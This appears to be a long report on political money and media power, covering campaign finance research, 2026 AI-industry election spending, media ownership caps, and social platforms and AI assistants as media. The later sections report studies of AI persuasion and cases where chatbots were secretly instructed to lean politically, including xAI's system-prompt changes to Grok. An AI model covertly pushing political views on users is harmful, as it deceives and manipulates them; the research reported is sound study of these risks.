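*Citizens United* made it possible to test the effects of that outside spending, because it ended bans on independent election spending by companies in about half the states. "Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy" (2021), by Martin Gilens, Shawn Patterson and Pavielle Haines, compares the states that lost their bans with states that never had one, weighted so that past policies matched. After the ruling, the states that lost their bans adopted policies friendlier to companies on matters that affect companies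 broadly, but did not shift on issues of little concern to business. An earlier study by Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams associated the ruling with a rise of about four percentage points in Republicans' chances of winning state house races, which suggests one way policy could have changed.

Republicans did very well across the country in 2010, and if other causes helped them more in the states that lost their bans, the method might not fully correct for that. But opinion on unrelated issues did not shift, which counts against that explanation. The result also matters for the argument that political money always gets around limits. Companies in these states could already influence elections in other ways, such as through political action committees. If those had been perfect substitutes, lifting the ban would have changed nothing.

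Seattle has instead tried to spread political money more widely. Since 2017 the city has sent each registered voter four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office. Candidates who accept the vouchers agree to limits on their spending and donations, though the city can lift these limits if rivals spend more. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen, in "The Effects of Public Campaign Funding" (2022), compared council elections in Seattle with those in other West Coast cities. They estimated that the scheme increased total contributions by 53%, the number of donors by 350% and the number of candidates by 86%, and made incumbents less successful. The extra money came from people giving less than $200, and large private donations did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

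These effects are striking, but they come from one city and a few elections. Fewer than one in ten residents use their vouchers. Jennifer Heerwig and Brian McCabe found that voucher users resemble the electorate more closely than cash donors do, but still tend to be older, richer and whiter than the city as a whole. Vouchers also do not limit outside spending. In 2019, Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business group supporting candidates for the seven council seats up for election. Only two of the group's candidates won, and some commentators thought the gift had provoked voters.

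The vouchers are legally more secure than Arizona's extra grants. The Washington Supreme Court unanimously upheld the voucher program in 2019, rejecting property owners' complaint that their taxes were paying for speech they disagreed with.

### Two AI networks at the 2026 midterms

The US congressional elections of November 2026 were the first in which people with money in artificial intelligence spent heavily on both sides of a dispute about regulating it. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million. Its group Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (Scripps News, 2026).

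Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, of whom 41 won, with two races still undecided at the time of the report. Public First backed 17, of whom ten won. Leading the Future's higher win rate may reflect the seats it chose rather than the effect of its spending. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes most of the general-election seats where it supported candidates as safe. If 38 of its 48 candidates had each had a 97% chance of winning and the other ten an even chance, about 42 would have won on average even if the network had spent nothing.

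Donors may back likely winners because they want friends in office, which gives them a high win rate, or they may help candidates in trouble, which gives them a low one. A super PAC with close links to Leading the Future spent millions in South Carolina to help Darline Graham, a struggling Republican senator in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. She lost, but the result doesn't show whether she would have lost by more without the money.

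Many other well-funded candidates also lost. NDTV Profit puts Elon Musk's spending at more than $445 million, almost four times as much as both AI networks together. Miller and colleagues report that about $224 million of it went to supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. Advertisements may have had little chance of swaying voters in a year of strong feeling against the president's party and against data centres. These losses fit older research. In 1994, the economist Steven Levitt compared pairs of candidates who faced each other more than once and estimated that an extra $100,000 won a House candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. In 2018, Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and concluded that contact from campaigns persuades almost nobody in general elections.

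Primaries differ from general elections because voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates, and Kalla and Broockman found more evidence of persuasion in them. The contest that drew the most attention was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law, lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and he blamed AI "oligarchs". But Public First reportedly spent nearly twice as much, $15 million, to help him. Either attacks were worth more per dollar than support, or something other than this money decided the race, and one election isn't enough to tell which.

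These figures are uncertain to varying degrees. Public First supplied its own total, and the total for Leading the Future is only a minimum. Each network includes super PACs, which report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, and non-profit groups, which report less. Each network also has some choice about which candidates to count as its own. NDTV Profit reports that the industry side spent $4.1 million on the South Carolina race, while Miller and colleagues report $4.8 million. The $8 million spent against Bores is a firmer figure because Scripps News checked the commission's records.

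A win rate also doesn't measure how legislators behave afterwards, which may be what donors care about most. The early signs are mixed. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out for state AI rules that its funders opposed. But a legislator who watched Bores lose may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and that decision would not appear in spending records. The network had announced commitments of $140 million, much more than its reported spending, so the threat of further spending remained after the vote. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress will fear voters more than the industry's money. He may be right, since two-thirds of voters told a national exit poll that AI will do more harm than good.

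The industry does not need a majority to block a bill, however. Most bills need 60 of the 100 Senate votes, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election, so 41 senators can stop a bill that most voters want.

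## From wealth to news: limits on media ownership

A rich person who has reached the legal limit on campaign spending can still buy a newspaper. Campaign spending laws generally exempt news and comment, so the paper's editors can attack a candidate every day for years, right up to the vote. Many countries therefore limit how much of the news one owner may control. Like the court order against Pullman's company, these limits restrict what a rich owner may own.

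### What a limit can count

The simplest rule limits the number of outlets one owner can hold, but it treats a television station in New York the same as one in rural Montana. Legislators can instead limit the share of the population that an owner's outlets reach, though this counts people who rarely tune in. A limit on market share avoids that problem because it is based on viewing time or copies sold. Regulators usually measure market share within a single medium, however, so an owner can be large in newspapers, television and radio without exceeding the limit in any of them.

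The economist Andrea Prat proposed using voters' attention to measure media power. *Media Power* (Prat 2018) defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters choose differently from how they would if reporting were unbiased. Researchers first survey people about which news sources they follow (Kennedy and Prat 2019). They divide each person's attention equally among those sources, so someone who follows four gives each a quarter. A source's attention share, *a*, is the average of these fractions over all voters.

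Prat then considers the worst case, in which an owner backs one candidate whatever the facts and voters believe all they are told. In a simplified version of his model, suppose a candidate would win a share *s* of the vote under unbiased reporting. The owner's support raises this to *a* + (1 − *a*)*s*. She wins if the result is at least half, so the largest deficit the owner can overturn is

power = *a* / (1 − *a*)

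for attention shares up to a half, and 100% above that. An owner with 20% of attention has a maximum power of 25%, enough to rescue a candidate who would otherwise have lost by 62.5% to 37.5%.

Suppose a town has 100 voters. Sixty follow the same television station, radio station, website and magazine, and the other forty read only a tabloid. One company owns the television and radio stations, and the website, magazine and tabloid each have a different owner.

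| Owner | Outlets | Voters reached | Share of combined audience | Attention share | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcaster | 2 | 60% | 43% | 30% | 43% |
| Tabloid owner | 1 | 40% | 14% | 40% | 67% |
| Website owner | 1 | 60% | 21% | 15% | 18% |
| Magazine owner | 1 | 60% | 21% | 15% | 18% |

The broadcaster is the largest owner by number of outlets and by share of the combined audience, and the tabloid owner is the smallest. But the tabloid's readers get their news from no other source. If its owner bought the website, he would have 36% of the combined audience, which many limits would allow, but 55% of attention, which in the worst case would be enough to elect any candidate he chose.

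The formula gives an upper bound, because real voters discount what they read. According to Columbia Business School's *Who Controls Votes*, Prat and Patrick Kennedy found that in each of 36 countries at least one organisation had an attention share of 8% or more. If every voter were naive, such an organisation could overturn a lead of nearly nine percentage points. If only a quarter were naive and the rest ignored it, it could overturn a lead of about two points. The measure also leaves out entertainment. Economists have found that Italians who received Silvio Berlusconi's channels early, when they carried almost no news, were later more likely to vote for his party.

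Even so, attention share is the best of these measures for judging a merger, because it doesn't depend on whether people get their news in print, on the radio or on social media. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* proposes using it this way. The main drawback of attention share is that it relies on surveys, and a company could reasonably object if a regulator blocked its merger because of what people remembered reading.

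### Baker's case for many owners

Competition authorities ask whether a merger will raise prices or reduce choice. A newspaper in Ohio and one in Oregon share hardly any readers, so one company can usually buy both. The American legal scholar C. Edwin Baker thought this question missed most of what matters. His *Media Concentration and Democracy* (2007) argued for spreading ownership widely even where competition is healthy.

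Baker mainly argued that the ability to shape public opinion is a form of political power, which a democracy should distribute as widely as it can. If one company buys two hundred local papers from two hundred owners, each town keeps its paper, but one person can now decide what counts as news in all of them. Baker also saw dispersed ownership as a safeguard against abuse. A country with many media owners is unlikely to have a leader like Silvio Berlusconi, who controlled Italy's three main private television channels when he first became prime minister in 1994. Finally, Baker expected some of the many owners to care enough about journalism to accept lower profits, whereas a large company would cut reporters to satisfy its shareholders.

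According to a review of *Media Concentration and Democracy*, Baker conceded that the first argument rests on its moral appeal rather than on evidence. Studies showing that chains publish as wide a range of opinion as independent papers therefore don't refute it. Like Pettit's objection to the kindly master, the argument is that an owner's power to impose an editorial line is objectionable whether or not he uses it.

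Taken alone, Baker's principle sets no obvious limit on how widely ownership should be spread. Ten thousand tiny owners would distribute power better than two hundred, but few of them could afford to have a reporter spend six months investigating a hospital. Baker said the principle was always a proper reason to oppose concentration, "whether or not a conclusive" one, so he could accept a merger if its supporters showed that it would pay for better reporting.

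### Press freedom and failing newspapers

The most serious objection to limits on ownership is that they stop people from publishing. If the state bars a rich woman from buying a third newspaper, it takes away an opportunity to speak. Defenders can answer that she may still print whatever she likes in the two she owns, and that the limit applies to every owner regardless of opinion. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this argument in 1978, when it upheld a ban on owning a newspaper and a broadcasting station in the same town. But the justices relied partly on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, a reason that does not apply to newspapers or websites.

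The objection is stronger against rules that let officials decide case by case, because an official who can approve or refuse a purchase can use that power to reward friendly coverage. A fixed limit leaves officials less room to do this.

Another objection is that a large owner may be the only buyer for a paper that would otherwise close, and two papers with one owner may be better than one surviving paper. In 1981 Rupert Murdoch, who already owned two of Britain's biggest-selling papers, bought *The Times* and *The Sunday Times*. The government did not refer the purchase to the monopolies commission, saying that the papers were losing money and might close. Critics disputed this, especially for *The Sunday Times*. A country that allows this exception should make the seller prove that it looked for other buyers, and perhaps accept a lower price from one of them.

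### Do owners follow their audience?

Some economists think that owners have little influence over content because readers won't buy a newspaper they disagree with. The best evidence for this comes from Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's "What Drives Media Slant?" (2010), which measured how often more than 400 US daily newspapers used phrases favored by Republicans in Congress, such as "death tax", and phrases favored by Democrats, such as "estate tax". Newspapers in more Republican areas used the Republican phrases more. Readers' preferences accounted for about 20% of the variation in slant, and ownership accounted for far less. After adjusting for geography, two newspapers with the same owner were hardly more alike than two with different owners.

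"Local News and National Politics" (2019), by Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain, examines how news coverage changed at a group of local television stations after the Sinclair Broadcast Group, known for its conservative politics, bought them in 2017. It uses transcripts from 743 stations to compare the news on the acquired stations, before and after the sale, with the news on other stations in the same towns. After Sinclair took over, the share of time given to national politics rose by about three percentage points, roughly a quarter of its usual level, mostly at the expense of local politics. Coverage also moved to the right. The audience fell slightly, which is hard to explain if Sinclair was only giving viewers what they wanted.

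Vincent Bolloré, a French billionaire, gained control of the Canal+ television group in 2015. "Hosting Media Bias" (2022), by Julia Cagé, Moritz Hengel, Nicolas Hervé and Camille Urvoy, examines his influence using records of who spoke on French television and radio between 2002 and 2020. They sorted guests by political leaning and compared Bolloré's channels with others before and after the takeover. After the takeover, his channels gave a larger share of speaking time to guests from the radical right, and presenters who stayed largely went along with the change. His news channel, CNews, later became the most watched in France. Because the change in guests came first and may have attracted viewers who shared the new outlook, the channel's popularity doesn't show that he was following his audience.

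Sheldon Adelson, the casino owner who failed to get Newt Gingrich chosen by Republicans, seems to have had more success in Israel. In 2007 he launched *Israel Hayom*, a free daily that consistently supported Benjamin Netanyahu, and within a few years it was the country's most widely read weekday paper. "How the Ultrarich Use Media Ownership as a Political Investment" (2022), by Guy Grossman, Yotam Margalit and Tamar Mitts, compared changes in voting across places with different exposure to the paper. It concluded that the paper moved votes to Netanyahu's Likud party and the right, by enough to matter in Israel's close elections. *Haaretz* reported that *Israel Hayom* lost about 730 million shekels in its first seven years, losses that would have led an owner seeking profit to change the paper or close it.

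The findings differ mostly because the studies examined different kinds of owners. Gentzkow and Shapiro's sample consisted largely of papers owned by ordinary companies, which had little reason to lose readers for a political cause. The later studies examined owners already well known for their politics, so they don't show how common such owners are. The methods also differ. Comparing many papers at one moment can miss the influence of an owner who buys papers in places that already agree with him, whereas a takeover study compares the same outlet under two owners. Market pressure also seems weak. Sinclair lost a few viewers, and a rich owner can absorb a much larger loss.

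Most owners, then, probably do follow their audience, but a minority can move an outlet a long way from it. An ownership limit is therefore something like insurance, restricting many harmless companies to reduce the damage that an occasional owner like Bolloré can do. But it would not have stopped Adelson, who founded one newspaper and bought no rival. Israeli legislators tried to stop him with a bill against free newspapers like his, which passed a preliminary vote in 2014. Prosecutors later accused Netanyahu of discussing such restrictions with the publisher of a competing paper in return for friendlier coverage, which he denies. If the accusation is true, the two men used the proposed limit itself to bargain for influence.

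### The American cap

The United States has long limited how many television stations one company may own. Commissioner Anna Gomez of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, recounts the history in her dissent from its latest decision, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2026). The limit rose from three stations to five in 1944, seven in 1954 and twelve in 1984, when the commission also barred any owner from reaching more than 25% of the national audience. Congress raised that figure to 35% in 1996. When the commission raised it to 45% in 2003, Congress had it set at 39%.

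The cap was a crude measure because it counted the households a station could reach, whether or not they watched it. An unpopular station therefore counted as much toward the limit as a popular one with the same reach. Mondaq's *FCC Eliminates National Television Audience Reach Cap* (2026) notes that the cap also counted only half the reach of stations on ultra-high frequencies, whose signals were once weaker. A company that owned only such stations could reach 78% of households and still comply.

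On 6 August 2026, the commission voted two to one to repeal the cap, effective 11 January 2027. Under its order (Federal Register, 2026), it will review large mergers one by one, judging their effect on local service, competition and diversity of viewpoint. The commission argued that streaming services face no such limit and already reach more than 80% of American adults, as IBC reports. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness between companies, but a weaker argument for more concentration in local news, which few streaming services produce.

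Gomez argues that only Congress may lift the cap and that station groups will use their new size to dictate what local stations broadcast. Unions and non-profit groups have asked a federal appeals court to suspend the repeal (Butts, 2026, *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule*). Cable companies, which fear that larger station groups will charge them more to carry their channels, have challenged the repeal in a different court (Jacobson, 2026, *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion*).

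Under the new approach, opponents of a merger will have to show that the deal itself would cause harm, compared with where the market was already heading. This could let ownership concentrate through a series of purchases that each add only a little. A cap prevents this without anyone having to prove that the last purchase was harmful.

Case-by-case review also gives the commission more power over broadcasters. In a preliminary ruling on 25 November, federal judge Loren AliKhan found that the commission had misused its existing power by reviewing ABC's station licences early in retaliation for coverage and jokes that President Trump disliked, and she blocked the reviews. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she counted eleven calls by Trump in two years for ABC to lose its licences. ABC's lawyers said the pressure had already changed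 what the network broadcast. A company that needs the commission's approval for a merger has a similar reason to avoid offending the president.

Earlier in 2026 the commission had already waived the cap to let Nexstar buy a rival, Tegna, which owned 64 full-power stations, for $6.2 billion. Free Press, a campaign group that opposes the deal, says the combined company would reach 80% of US households, according to Common Dreams' *Coalition Files Emergency Motion to Stop Trump FCC From Unleashing Media Consolidation*. Several states and the satellite company DirecTV sued under competition law, and a court has stopped Nexstar from integrating Tegna while the case continues. *9th Circ. Probes Nexstar Plan To Carve Out Tegna Stations* (Clough, 2026) reports that appeal judges asked in November how the two companies could partly combine in the meantime. With the cap gone, competition law may be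 the main remaining obstacle to such mergers, and Baker thought its test too narrow.

### One owner for CBS News and CNN

In the largest media merger of 2026, Paramount, which owns CBS, bought Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN, for $111 billion. The deal joined two of the country's best-known news organisations, but it did not involve the cap, because Warner held no broadcast stations and so did not increase Paramount's reach as the commission measures it. The Justice Department approved the merger in June without requiring the companies to sell anything. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle and an ally of Trump, financed much of the deal, and his son David runs the merged company, called Skydance.

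NBC Palm Springs' *Trump Administration DOJ Approves Massive Paramount-Warner Bros. Discovery Merger* (2026) reports that critics such as Senator Elizabeth Warren called the approval political favouritism, and that some had already accused Paramount of changing CBS News to please the president. Paramount executives privately dismissed the charge of cronyism. The risk exists either way, because an owner who wants a government's permission for a large purchase has something to gain from kinder coverage.

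It is too early to know whether CNN's reporting will change. Its chief executive, Mark Thompson, has kept his post and said he is confident that the new owners support independent news, according to CinemaBlend's *I’ve Wondered If Bari Weiss’ CBS News Will Merge With CNN*. David Ellison has not ruled out combining the two newsrooms. Financial pressure is more immediate. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *CNN employees accept buyout offers after close of merger* (2026) reports that Skydance carries $80 billion of debt, plans to save more than $6 billion, and offered buyouts to CNN staff with more than 15 years' service. Baker's worry about owners who lack the money to be patient applies here even if the Ellisons never interfere with coverage.

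### Germany and the European Union

In Germany, the states' broadcasting treaty lets a private company run any number of national television channels unless it gains dominant power over public opinion. The treaty presumes such power when the company's channels average 30% of viewing over a year, or 25% if the company is also dominant in a related media market. An independent commission assesses whether a company has this power.

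In 2006 the commission blocked the publisher Axel Springer from buying the television group ProSiebenSat.1. The group had about 22% of viewing, but Springer also owned *Bild*, Germany's best-selling newspaper. The commission converted the influence of Springer's publications into an equivalent share of television viewing, which brought the total above 40%. German courts later ruled that the commission had overstepped the law, because the television share was too low to justify adding the rest. The commission had tried to use something close to Prat's measure without a statute that clearly allowed it. A rule based on viewing within Germany also does little to limit foreign owners. In 2025 a company controlled by the Berlusconi family took over ProSiebenSat.1.

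The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires every member state to assess media mergers that could significantly affect pluralism and editorial independence, separately from any competition review. It sets no numerical limit on ownership. Assessors must consider how the merger would affect public opinion, including online, what safeguards editors have, and whether the companies would survive without it. A board of national regulators can give an opinion but cannot block a deal. The act also requires news organisations to publish who owns them.

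Hungary shows why the EU adopted the European Media Freedom Act. In 2018 owners friendly to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the transfer from review by declaring it of strategic national importance. The act makes such an exemption much harder to defend. But national authorities still assess these deals, so a government that controls its authority can expect a favourable assessment.

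### Changing who decides inside a newsroom

Other reforms let a rich person own an outlet but limit their control over it. For example, when Murdoch bought *The Times*, he promised to leave its editors alone and accepted independent directors to protect them. Harold Evans, the editor he appointed, left after about a year and accused him of breaking his promises. An owner who sets the budget can usually make an editor's position impossible without giving an order.

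A stronger guarantee would let journalists reject the owner's proposed editor. In 2023 the staff of the French Sunday paper *Le Journal du Dimanche* went on strike for forty days against a new editor from the far-right press, whose appointment they linked to Bolloré. They lost, and many left. A veto would have let them block the appointment. But it would also give journalists power that readers did not grant them, and a newsroom can have a narrow outlook too. A right to reject an editor is easier to defend than a right to choose one, because the owner still has to find someone both sides can accept.

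Cagé's proposal for non-profit newspapers would go further by reducing the votes of large investors. Suppose one rich investor supplies 70% of the capital, and thirty readers and journalists supply 1% each. His first 10% carries one vote per percentage point and the other 60% carries a third of a vote per point, so he has 30 votes and they have 30 between them. If he supplies 80%, he has about 33 votes to the small investors' 20 and controls the paper. The rule therefore works where small investors can raise almost a third of the money. Many struggling papers could not raise that much from them, and once the capital runs out, the rich investor can also refuse to provide more. Non-profit status alone guarantees little, since the foundation that took over Hungary's pro-government outlets was also a non-profit.

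Public money could fill that gap, but officials who hand it out could punish critics by withholding it. The American writers Robert McChesney and John Nichols proposed in 2010 that each adult receive an annual $200 voucher to give to a non-profit news organisation. If 5,000 residents of a town each gave $100 to the local paper, it would have $500,000 a year, enough for several reporters whose pay depended on no single donor. Some public body would have to decide which organisations qualify, and it should use simple tests, such as non-profit status and free access to the articles, that leave no room to judge opinions.

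Experience with Seattle's election vouchers suggests that many people would not use news vouchers, and that those who did would be older and richer than average. They might also give mostly to outlets that confirm their views. The vouchers would then spread power over the news more widely, as Baker wanted, but do little to improve its quality. The program could require outlets that receive vouchers to employ reporters who cover local government, though each added condition would give the officials who enforce it more influence over the outlets.

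## Social platforms and AI assistants as media

A newspaper prints the same edition for everyone, so a reader who doubts its fairness can compare it with a rival. Social media companies show almost entirely other people's posts, and decide which ones each user sees and in what order. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes its answers for one person at a time, usually in private. Two people can therefore get quite different political material from the same service without knowing it, and critics have no common version to examine.

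### Where an owner can intervene

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that a platform builds a feed by filtering the available posts down to a shortlist for each user and then ranking the shortlist. If a platform's owner disliked reports of a strike at one of his factories, his engineers could rank posts about it slightly lower. A search would still find the posts, and their writers would notice only that few people had read them, which is true of most posts.

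An owner also chooses the default settings. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, surveyed American users of Elon Musk's platform X in 2023 and found that 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The others had chosen a feed of the latest posts from accounts they followed. Anyone can see what the default is but not how it affects opinion, and the owner can always say he chose it for convenience.

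Much of the control over AI assistants lies in training. Developers first train a language model, the program behind an assistant, to predict text, and then adjust it using ratings of its answers from people who follow guidelines. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, points out that whoever writes these guidelines has to decide which political questions have a right answer and whose views deserve a hearing. An owner could have one page of the guidelines rewritten, and the change would show up months later as small differences across millions of answers.

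Hidden instructions work much faster. Companies usually place a text called a system prompt before each conversation, and a sentence added to it takes effect for everyone at once and can be deleted just as quickly. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that in February 2025 users found such an instruction in Grok, the assistant made by Musk's company xAI. It had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. The company blamed an employee. Timoneda writes that because developers disclose only part of what they do, outsiders usually cannot tell whether training, an instruction or a later filter produced a given answer.

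### How far a conversation can move people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of AI persuasion so far. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, had a text conversation of about 14 minutes with a partner who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. They were not told whether the partner was a person or an AI system. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

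| Persuader | Average shift, compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to the debaters' length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims were more persuasive, and false claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones.

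In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of the change in opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The participants were also paid volunteers, whereas ordinary voters can end the conversation. But many people talk to an assistant every day, and these experiments did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

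AI help with writing can also change opinions. In two experiments with 2,582 participants, people wrote about issues such as the death penalty while an AI tool suggested sentence endings that favoured one side. Their views moved towards that side, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that explaining the bias to people, before or after they wrote, made no difference. A warning did weaken ChatGPT's influence in a survey experiment with 2,144 Americans, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). Those participants were openly arguing with the chatbot about economic policy, which may have put them more on guard than people accepting help with a sentence.

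In all these studies, researchers told the AI which way to push. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also tested models without such instructions. Voters who discussed a policy with a model told to argue one side moved more than ten points further than voters who talked to the same models without that instruction. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the experiment was large enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful. If this holds up, deliberate instructions matter far more than the leanings a model picks up by accident.

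A chatbot that has been instructed to take a political side can sway users who don't know about the instruction. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans played a mayor dividing money between four public services with a chatbot's advice. The researchers had secretly told some copies of the chatbot to lean left and others to lean right. Democrats who got the conservative version moved an average of 5.7% of the budget out of education and 5.5% into veterans' services. Noticing the bias did not protect participants from its influence.

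### What owners have done

Experiments like these show what an owner could achieve, but not that any owner has tried. Gauthier and colleagues came closer by studying X without its cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed, paid them to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks, and collected final responses from 4,965 of them.

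Chronological feed users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on current issues than those who did not switch. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties did not change. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed showed about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations.

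Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. People who had tried the algorithmic feed had started following conservative activists they found there, and would keep seeing those activists' posts on any feed. The two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers could not measure, since people on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it.

None of this shows that Musk ordered a tilt to the right. A formula that rewards likes and comments might produce one unintentionally. Earlier research also found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, six years before Musk bought the platform.

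The evidence about Grok is more direct. In 2025 a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer became low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper checked for a pattern by putting the same 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts xAI had used at different times. FlowingData (2025) reports that by 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, mainly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues. Later changes brought Grok back towards the centre, according to Digital Watch's *Musk's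 influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

This is good evidence that the company's instructions changed Grok's politics, and that some changes followed its owner's complaints. It is also evidence that he could not control Grok's politics precisely, since many answers moved left even after he complained that it was too "woke". Nobody has shown that the changes affected anyone's vote.

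More recent findings are mixed. Timoneda compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July by having scripted users reveal their politics and then ask about abortion. When the older version took a position, it mostly matched the user's politics, whether liberal or conservative. The newer one still did this for conservatives but not for liberals. Timoneda cannot say whether xAI intended the change. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared biographies of 1,614 American politicians in Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, with those in Wikipedia. Grokipedia's biographies of the most conservative politicians leaned further right than Wikipedia's, and those of the most liberal leaned further left. Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent heavily got no detectable extra help from Grokipedia.

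### Two accounts of what is wrong

Lazar argues that platforms govern public communication because they make and enforce its rules. Philosophers usually judge such power by the standard of free expression, which he thinks is necessary but too narrow. That standard is enough to explain why a platform should not delete a nurse's post about her hospital, but not to decide whether the post should appear above a football result, because one post must come first and neither author has a right to that place. Companies now decide this largely by what will keep people on the site.

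He therefore calls for a theory of communicative justice, which would set out what those who distribute attention should aim at, what procedures they should follow and who has the right to decide. His own version is democratic and egalitarian. Who decides is the hardest question, because citizens who disagree about politics will also disagree about which posts deserve attention. Lazar wrote about platforms, but the order in which an assistant presents arguments about rent control raises similar questions.

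*A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (Hoeksema, 2025) starts with the platform's owner instead. After Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he dismissed about half the staff, restored banned accounts and briefly suspended several journalists. He also polled users on whether he should step down as head of the company. They voted yes, and some months later he stepped down as chief executive but kept ownership of the company.

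Hoeksema objects that Musk could make these decisions without having to consider the interests of the people they affected, but he does not argue that the decisions were bad. A poll that the owner calls, and could have ignored, leaves users as dependent on his goodwill as before. On this view, as on Pettit's, an owner's unchecked discretion is wrong in itself, even if nobody has biased the feed. Hoeksema discusses remedies that change who is in control, including group ownership and public service media.

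The republican complaint is stronger against platforms than against AI assistants because platforms are harder to leave. Switching assistants is fairly easy, since a rival will answer the same question. Leaving a platform means losing touch with everyone who stays, and a candidate cannot leave if the voters are there. Even someone who has never used X has some reason to complain, because she lives under the governments that its users help to elect.

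### Do ownership limits carry over?

Musk owned no newspaper or television station when he bought Twitter, so a limit on press holdings would not have stopped him. A rule against combining different kinds of media might have stopped his AI company from buying X in 2025. That purchase put a large feed under the same owner as the assistant that many of its users ask to settle arguments. A legislature could require large platforms and assistants to have separate owners, as the United States once did with newspapers and broadcasters in the same town. Users would lose some convenience, but the rule would be simple, and officials could apply it without reviewing posts.

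A cap on attention share would be harder to apply to social platforms, because people who spend an hour on X spend it mostly on what others wrote. Counting the whole hour as Musk's would exaggerate his power, but some of it should count because X ranks the posts. With assistants, regulators would have to count models instead of brands, because ten apps may use the same model and so reflect the same training decisions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the makers of persuasive models could gain influence even if everybody had equal access, by deciding which positions the models will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion might also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

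A platform can also pass the limit simply because people like it, and no regulator could sensibly order it to turn users away. Splitting it would separate friends unless the resulting companies had to exchange posts, as telephone companies connect one another's calls. Attention share is therefore probably more useful as a threshold for extra duties than as a cap. The European Union already does roughly this for platforms with more than 45 million users there.

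### Carriers, choice and published instructions

Some American politicians want social platforms to work like telephone companies, which carry every call regardless of what is said. In 2021 Texas barred the largest platforms from removing posts for the opinions they express. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to lower courts in 2024, but the majority wrote that a platform's choices about its main feed are expression, which a state may not override to get the balance of views it prefers. Carrying everything would also be impractical, because a platform that didn't select or rank posts would fill with spam. The telephone model doesn't fit AI assistants, because they write their answers rather than carry other people's messages.

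The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed in 2020 that users should be able to choose outside companies to filter and rank what a platform shows them. One person might pick a feed run by a newspaper, another a feed run by a church. The platform's owner would keep the network but lose much of his power over what gets attention. Bluesky, a smaller network, already lets users choose feeds built by other people.

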